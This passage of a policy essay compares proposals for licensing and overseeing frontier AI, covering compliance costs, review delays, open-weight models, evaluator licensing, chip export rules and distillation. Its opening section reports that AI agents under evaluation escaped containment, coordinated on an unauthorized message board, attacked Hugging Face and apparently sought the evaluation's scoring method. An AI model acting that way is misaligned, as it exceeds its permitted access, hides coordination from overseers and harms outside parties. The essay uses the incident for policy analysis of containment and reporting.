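The best evidence of actual harm comes from July 2026, when some of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

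Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, relays a Reuters report that OpenAI agents hacked into a German website in May and turned it into a message board for each other. OpenAI officials knew about this for weeks before it became public.

These incidents are strong evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its agents and that this can harm outsiders. They are weaker evidence for requiring approval before release, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. A regulator that examined models only when companies wanted to sell them would have acted too late. Under SAFE AI, evaluators would also test models before internal use, and the July version of FRONTIER would have let Commerce restrict a model that a company used only internally.

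Mandatory testing could make break-ins more common, since the agents escaped during a test of dangerous skills. A law that requires such tests should also require companies to contain the agents being tested. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia sought such a requirement after the break-in.

The incident also exposes a gap in reporting rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes harm such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An escape that injured nobody might not qualify. The July version of FRONTIER listed loss of control itself as an incident.

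The break-in is little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe large enough to meet FRONTIER's definition, which uses much the same damage threshold as Anthropic's draft. It is also no reason to keep newcomers out, because OpenAI was one of the richest companies in the industry and would have met any licensing test based on money, staff or published safety plans. Existing law offers some remedy after the fact. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, alleging inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

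### What compliance costs

Suppose a law costs each developer it covers $10 million a year for staff, paperwork and outside tests. The table shows the effect on developers of different sizes, first if the law covers all of them and then if it covers only those with at least $500 million in revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no threshold | Cost as a share of revenue, $500 million threshold |
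|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100% | 0 |
| $499 million | 2% | 0 |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The threshold exempts the $10 million firm from a cost that would have consumed all its revenue. The $500 million firm, which is much more likely to challenge the incumbents, still pays a share of its revenue 100 times the share that the largest firm pays.

The threshold also creates a jump in costs. A firm whose revenue grows from $499 million to $500 million takes in $1 million more but faces a $10 million bill. The government could phase in a fee, for example by charging 2 percent of revenue above $500 million, with a maximum fee of $10 million. A firm with $600 million in revenue would then pay $2 million. The cost of tests and staff is harder to phase in, unless the government pays part of it.

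FRONTIER's July version handled this better by adding duties as companies grew. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending needed a permanent evaluator. For a developer with $5 billion in revenue, our illustrative cost would be 0.2 percent of that revenue.

A compute threshold also exempts many small firms. If a chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching a threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs about $110 million. A company with $10 million in revenue could afford that only with outside investment. If the price of computing halves, the same threshold covers a training run that costs $55 million. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Congress would have had to approve it. FRONTIER's July version let a new official in the Commerce Department raise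 its thresholds by regulation.

Revenue thresholds leave a safety gap, because a well-funded start-up may train a very capable model before it sells anything. The June draft of the Great American AI Act exempted developers with $50 million or less in revenue, however much compute they used. A regulator that closes this gap will regulate some companies with little revenue, but their investors will be able to afford a training run costing $100 million or more.

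### Why delay may matter more than fees

Suppose a start-up has finished a model that would earn $20 million a month, and it spends $15 million a month on staff and computers. During a six-month review, it goes without $120 million in sales and spends $90 million, nine years' worth of the compliance cost above. Some of those sales would come later, but a model loses value as competitors release better ones. An incumbent waiting for the same approval can keep selling its older models. It loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought, and it gains if the start-up runs out of money.

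The wait for a license depends on the regulator's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a testing requirement is only as strong as the capacity of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to keep up with new models. If the agency received 14 models a year and could review only 10, then after three years 12 models would be waiting, and a new applicant would wait more than 14 months. The first cellular systems took longer than that to reach customers, and the local telephone company's existing business was safe in the meantime.

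Because there are few frontier developers, a well-staffed agency could avoid such a queue. The Institute counts roughly five leading labs and suggests that government assessments might be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. This would be less true if licensing spread to many smaller models.

### Open-weight models

A power to block works poorly on open-weight models, because an order reaches the developer but not the copies that people have already downloaded. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, illustrates the problem. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a duty on developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. A developer cannot do that to a model on someone else's computer, so the duty,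 taken literally, would ban the most powerful open-weight models even though it does not mention them.

The strongest safety argument for requiring approval before release is that checking beforehand is worth more when a mistake is permanent. The check would have to be stricter for a downloadable model than for one that stays on its developer's computers, because people who download a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covered open-source releases, possibly for this reason.

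The argument against such a rule is also strong. Open-weight models let companies and researchers build on them without paying an incumbent or depending on its approval, so blocking these models removes a source of competition. Outsiders can also examine them for flaws. An American licensing rule does not bind foreign developers such as DeepSeek, whose models Americans can download. If a comparable foreign model is already available, blocking an American one would reduce competition without making anyone much safer.

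A regulator could therefore ask how much danger a new model adds. FRONTIER's July definition of catastrophic risk takes a similar approach for weapons, counting only help that is "not otherwise publicly available". A new open-weight model that does no more than existing ones would pass, while the first to give reliable help with a biological weapon would not. One weakness of this test is that every release makes the next one look less dangerous. But it gives open-weight developers a standard they can try to meet, rather than ruling out all open-weight models.

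### Political misuse

Officials who can withhold approval can use that power to punish critics, reward friends or demand unrelated concessions. They may never have to refuse anyone, because they could approve a friendly company in a week and leave another waiting for months without a decision it can challenge.

The US government already restricts frontier models without a licensing law. In June 2026, members of Congress from both parties asked what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" were behind an export control decision on frontier AI (Office of Rep. Liccardo). In August, five Democratic senators protested the Trump administration's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) called haphazard. Their letter asked what process and standards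 the administration used to restrict a model's development, release, export or customers (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026).

An executive order set up a voluntary review of models before release. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A statute with clear criteria could therefore reduce arbitrary treatment, if officials stopped using informal pressure.

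All three federal bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at any time. The June draft would have written CAISI into law under a director chosen by that secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FCC has several commissioners with fixed terms, and the law limits how many can come from one party. That structure did not prevent the decisions that favored the networks or AT&T, but it produced public dissents such as Johnson's on the protective device. A secretary deciding alone might act faster in an emergency but leave less of a record.

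The July version of FRONTIER would have made its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still have restricted a model by citing another reason, such as export policy.

### Licensing the evaluators

FRONTIER would require licenses for evaluators but not for developers. In the July version, a Commerce Department official would license and oversee private evaluators. Each of the largest developers would have to hire an evaluator and let it see the developer's unredacted records at any time. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the secretary. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the evaluators were still independent of the industry.

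This helps competition because a new developer needs nobody's permission to start. The government also does not have to employ every expert. Supporters hope that evaluators will compete to develop better tests, which a government agency might be slow to adopt.

Licensing evaluators does not determine what they should measure. Under Part 68, laboratories checked telephones against published limits on voltage and signal strength, whereas FRONTIER's benchmark is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent evaluators could disagree about the same model because one valued the benefits more highly. A developer would then have a reason to hire that evaluator, even if both had licenses.

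Licensed evaluators could also become a bottleneck. If only three firms qualified and the largest developers booked most of their staff, newcomers would have to wait. FRONTIER avoids much of this problem by not requiring smaller developers to hire evaluators. The problem could be worse under MONITOR, which combines private evaluators with approval before release, so a developer that could not find an evaluator could not sell its model. Government evaluators, as in SAFE AI, avoid the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their evaluators, but political appointees would ultimately supervise them.

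### Standards, tests, deadlines and appeals

SAFE AI commits most clearly to government standards that models would have to meet. The July version of FRONTIER gave Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for companies' safety plans, but the current version has no binding federal safety standards. The EU has published a code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act. The state laws mostly leave developers to write their own plans and then require them to follow those plans.

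All three federal bills and the Illinois law provide for outside evaluation. EU law lets the Commission test models but relies first on the developer. California and New York rely on the developer, though a new proposal in California would add monitors.

Deadlines are the weakest point of these proposals. FRONTIER's emergency orders would expire after 45 days if provisional and 90 days if final, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding of danger. Hashim and colleagues mention no time limit for approvals under MONITOR. They criticize SAFE AI because most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although its emergency power would apply almost immediately. A deadline also needs a consequence if the regulator misses it. The MITRE study of low-power FM arrived about two years late, and the restriction on new stations stayed in force throughout. A law could allow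 release when the regulator misses its deadline, or require the regulator to ask a court for more time. Automatic release would be risky for open-weight models, so the court option suits such models better.

FRONTIER also has the most detailed appeal process. A developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, says SAFE AI would provide due process but doesn't explain the procedure. The comparison of the bills mentions no appeal under MONITOR. In the EU, developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts.

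Even with a good appeal process, relief can come too late for a small company. Under FRONTIER, a provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days. The start-up in the example above would spend about $67 million in that time and might not recover it even if it won in court.

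## Proposals to control access to computing power

A regulator deciding whether to approve or block a model can check the amount of compute behind it more easily than what it can do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains why regulating compute appeals to governments. Developers often learn a model's abilities only after training it, but they know beforehand roughly how many operations the training will take. The largest training runs need enormous, expensive data centers, which are hard to hide. Very few companies can supply the chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each good on the main international list of nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

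The approach depends on bigger training runs continuing to produce better models. Belfield concedes that it would be much less effective if developers found much more efficient methods or learned to train a model across scattered data centers. If past growth continues, a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 2,000 times the threshold in California's law. That would take tens of millions of Nvidia H100s, chips that analysts use as a unit of compute. In May 2026 the world had computing power equivalent to around 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

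### How few companies supply it

Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also dominate the business of renting out computers, according to *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024). OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on such companies for compute, and Google competes with both.

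Alternatives include dozens of newer cloud companies that specialize in AI. The largest, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of active data centers. Projects backed by foreign governments, though mostly owned by private companies, made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

The lead in models is shorter than the lead in chips. About five labs develop the most capable models, but the best open-weight models have trailed them by an average of only four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general index. In hacking ability, the gap was six to seven months in October. The UK's AI Safety Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Narechania and Sitaraman warn that open models do little to reduce concentration lower in the AI supply chain, because the models still need chips to run.

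### Export licenses

The United States has used its control over advanced chips to limit the AI models Chinese companies can train. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the export licenses. The law firm King & Spalding lists rules from October 2022, October 2023, October 2024 and December 2024 that restricted sales of advanced chips or of the machines that make them. The 2023 rule applied to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, so sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license too.

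In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms for chips. It also restricted the export of model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a model. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the restriction covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models were exempt, and a license requirement would have had little effect on files that anyone could already download.

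The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). It did not formally rescind most of the rule, including the part on weights, until November 2026. In the meantime, exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Chinese companies might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) responded in May 2026 with guidance that the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies was older than the diffusion rule and had never lapsed. Although the government did not enforce the rule on weights, it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026 and later lifted them.

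One large gap remained, because a Chinese company could rent chips in another country without importing any. A data center company in Singapore, Megaspeed International, came under suspicion of selling such access, according to McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains its main terms:

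- Exporters need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center providing significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. Linked data centers count as one.
- Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license.
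- Advanced chips now need a license to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is American.

An H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. At 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 760 chips would need more than eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore applies to ordinary commercial customers as well as companies training frontier models.

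The last item on the list is the kind of exemption that Yandle recommended scrutinizing. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a license to buy chips that an American company can install in Malaysia without one. The security reason for the difference is that American officials can more easily investigate and punish an American parent company. But whatever its purpose, the exemption also protects the largest cloud companies from local competitors.

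It is too early to measure the rule's effects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that cloud companies had seen $12.58 billion of business delayed or cancelled since the rule, and that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. For comparison, all the AI chips in the world needed a little over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures the day after BIS filed the rule.

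### What the companies wanted

Morrison Foerster attributes the May 2025 reversal of the diffusion rule partly to industry protests and partly to protests from allied governments. Nvidia publicly attacked the rule as soon as it appeared. Microsoft asked the new administration to loosen the limits on friendly countries in the middle tier, and Anthropic asked it to keep the rule and tighten parts of it.

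Each position suited the company's business. The five largest owners of compute provided about half of Nvidia's flagship AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025, so selling abroad was Nvidia's best chance of depending on them less. Microsoft builds data centers abroad. Anthropic buys compute and competes with Chinese labs, which export controls keep short of chips. Anthropic also had a motive other than profit, having long warned about what powerful models could do in the wrong hands.

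This history does not fit entry-barrier capture well, because the government began restricting chips for military reasons and the dominant chip company opposed the broadest rule. The decision not to enforce that rule looks more like corrosive capture, since it gave chip makers and cloud companies what they had asked for. But the allies' objections and a change of president could have led to the same decision without any lobbying.

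Companies apparently had less influence over the November 2026 rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Bypassing BIS may reduce the influence of companies that deal with it every day, but it may also leave out the officials who know the technology best. Companies can still submit comments until January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that they address the threshold and how the rule counts linked data centers.

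### Making large training runs conditional on oversight

Governments use export licenses to control who gets chips. Belfield would also regulate what companies do with those chips, in stages that get stricter as models become more dangerous.

1. A company notifies the government before a very large training run. Later it has to show that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually it may need approval.
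2. The company protects the model against theft, to a standard that the government sets.
3. Large data centers report how customers use their chips, and auditors check the reports. In one proposal, the auditor sends cryptographic challenges to chips at random. A chip that answers too late may be busy with a training run that nobody declared.
4. Independent evaluators test the model during and after training, and the regulator decides whether the company may release it.

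If a company refused, governments could stop it from accumulating enough chips for a frontier run. Belfield extends the idea to countries. An international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would certify each country's rules, and a country without certified rules could not import advanced chips.

Oversight that starts this early could cover incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which a check before release would miss. Belfield expects little harm to competition, because only a few companies can afford such runs and compliance would add little to the cost of each run.

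That seems right about fees and paperwork, but a slow review would favor incumbents here too. A start-up that had reserved 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months, would pay about $29 million for each month it waited for approval. A regulator could spare it much of this cost by reviewing its plans before it has to pay for the chips.

Belfield also suggests moving frontier training into one joint project run by the United States, its allies and private companies. A single project might be easier to secure than several competing labs. But it would create a single supplier, as Vail's bargain did, and the governments regulating it would also have a stake in it.

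### Duties to give access

Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, would instead start by requiring fair and non-discriminatory access to compute and models, subject to limits for national security and safety. In an essay for Brookings, he describes AI as a stack of chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and warns that a company controlling one layer can shut competitors out of the next. He expects competition to push down profits on models, which would give their owners a reason to favor their own applications. Safety audits and other oversight would come second, because he thinks auditors need to be able to see a system before they can audit it.

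Putting access rules before audit rules is hard to justify, because the two can proceed separately. An auditor needs confidential records and test versions of a model, and a customer's right to buy access at a fair price provides neither. Illinois has already required audits without requiring cloud providers to open their services to competitors.

Narechania and Sitaraman, both law professors, propose more specific tools from the regulation of railroads, telephones and other utilities.

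| Tool | Counterpart in telephone history | Use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | The 1984 break-up of AT&T | Cloud companies could not also sell models or applications |
| Equal access | Equal connections for long-distance carriers | Cloud companies would serve everyone at the same published prices |
| Interoperability | Interconnection and keeping one's number | Customers could switch easily between clouds or models |
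| Public option | None in these cases | A publicly owned cloud would compete with private ones |

They consider separation the easiest to enforce, because a regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. With equal access, it has to find out whether the company is quietly favoring itself. The break-up of AT&T supports their view. *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, which Lawrence wrote as policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, reports that the local Bell companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58 percent in 1986.

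### Investment, security and shortage

Companies may build less if they have to share what they build. Lawrence concludes from telephone history that competition between network owners, rather than mandatory sharing, produced regular upgrades. Justice Breyer had made a similar argument about leased lines. The argument applies less strongly to cloud companies, which already rent chips to competitors by choice. A duty to offer everyone the same terms would require less of them than the 1996 Act required of the Bell companies, and they would keep their revenue from renting. The argument applies more strongly to a regulated price, because a company that had to rent out its successful data centers at cost would still bear the whole loss on its failures.

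Security is a harder problem, because a cloud company required to serve everyone could rent chips to someone building a cyberweapon. Export rules also now require licenses for some of the customers that an access duty would protect. Telephone companies have handled a milder version of this conflict, since they serve almost everyone and also answer thousands of law enforcement requests a day, according to Lawrence. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that cloud companies could screen or license their users, though they admit that this might raise barriers to entry. Under Part 68, AT&T had to connect any equipment that met the FCC's published limits. A similar rule could require cloud companies to accept any customer that passed a published security check, so that they could not use safety as an excuse to refuse a competitor.

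Access rules can divide the supply of chips differently, but they don't increase it. Epoch AI found in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Suppose a cloud company owns 100,000 chips, its own lab wants all of them, and ten start-ups each want 10,000 for a three-month training run. Without a duty to share, the company may give its lab everything. If a rule gives everyone half of what they ask for, each start-up gets 5,000 chips and its run takes about six months.

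The company could instead publish a single price and raise it until demand matched supply. But its own lab's payments would stay within the company, so only the start-ups would bear the higher price. Equal prices therefore protect competitors much better when the owner of the chips has no lab of its own, or when a regulator limits the price. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest requiring chip makers to serve all customers equally "at least until" fabrication catches up with demand.

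### How compute differs from spectrum and telephone lines

| | Spectrum | Local telephone lines | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the supply fixed? | Yes | No, but a second line to each home may be wasteful | No, though chips are scarce now |
| Does one firm control a bottleneck? | Yes, if it holds all the suitable licenses | Yes, in most places before 1996 | No, though Nvidia comes closest |
| Do users gain from being connected? | Depends on the service | Yes | Only slightly |
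| Can rivals abroad escape the rule? | No | No | Partly |

The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A company that buys a radio frequency keeps its share of the band without buying more, but an owner of compute has to keep buying. If the five largest owners held 71 of every 100 units of compute, growth at this rate would add 230 units the next year, and they would have to buy about 163 of them to keep their share. So far, the largest owners have bought more than enough to keep theirs. Growth makes hoarding expensive, but it does not spread ownership by itself. It also weakens the case for a cap on compute like the FCC's cap on spectrum, since a company can often respond to a shortage of chips by ordering more.

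Unlike a household in 1995, an AI lab can choose among several clouds, and Google and Amazon offer alternatives to Nvidia's chips. But switching clouds can be difficult, and a supplier may not offer its best terms to a customer it competes with. Narechania argues that machine learning itself has features of a natural monopoly. Lawrence replies that mobile telephone networks also cost billions to build, yet still support several national competitors.

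The small telephone company in the first section lost customers because they could not call most of the town, but someone who uses a small lab's model can still send its answers to anybody. A popular model does have a related advantage, because its developer can learn from its users and improve it faster. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest requiring competitors to train shared models while each keeps its own data, a method known as federated learning. This would spread the benefit of users' data somewhat as interconnection spread the benefit of subscribers. It would also require competing labs to cooperate closely, which brings antitrust risks.

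Bell's customers could not switch to a foreign phone company. AI services cross borders easily, and Americans can download Chinese models that are a few months behind the best American ones, which limits how much an American lab can gain by shutting out its customers. The US government has more power over chips than over models because chips have so few suppliers.

### Distillation

Labs also restrict access through their terms of service. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. A November 2026 Reuters article, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, reported that the practice is common and not itself illegal, but that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors.

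This resembles Bell's refusal to interconnect in that each company sells to the public but forbids a use that would help a rival. A lab can also justify the restriction much as Vail did, by complaining that smaller rivals want to benefit from its spending for free. Lawrence compares restrictive licenses for models to AT&T's ban on attachments, though he was concerned with companies that build applications.

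The analogy between telephone interconnection and distillation fails in two ways. An independent telephone company needed Bell's network every time its customers called a Bell subscriber, but a distilled model works without the original, so a lab that forbids distillation makes its rival's training more expensive without making the finished product less useful. Interconnection also left each company with its own network to build and maintain, while distillation can reproduce much of the product itself, which is closer to using someone's patents.

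The 1956 decree, which made AT&T license its patents for free, helped start-ups in other industries. But AT&T had a protected telephone monopoly to pay for its research. AI labs have no such monopoly, so requiring them to permit distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) could discourage investment more than the decree did. Unlike connecting an ordinary telephone call, distillation can also pass on a dangerous ability without the original model's safeguards, and the training may use too little compute to cross a legal threshold.

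The labs' ban is also harder to enforce than Bell's was. Bell could disconnect a line, but a lab has to pick out distillation from millions of ordinary questions, and a foreign competitor may ignore the terms. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. The terms bind an American start-up much more tightly, since a lab can sue it or close its account. If a lab used them to stop a customer from building a product that copied nothing important and posed no danger, the comparison with AT&T would be much stronger.
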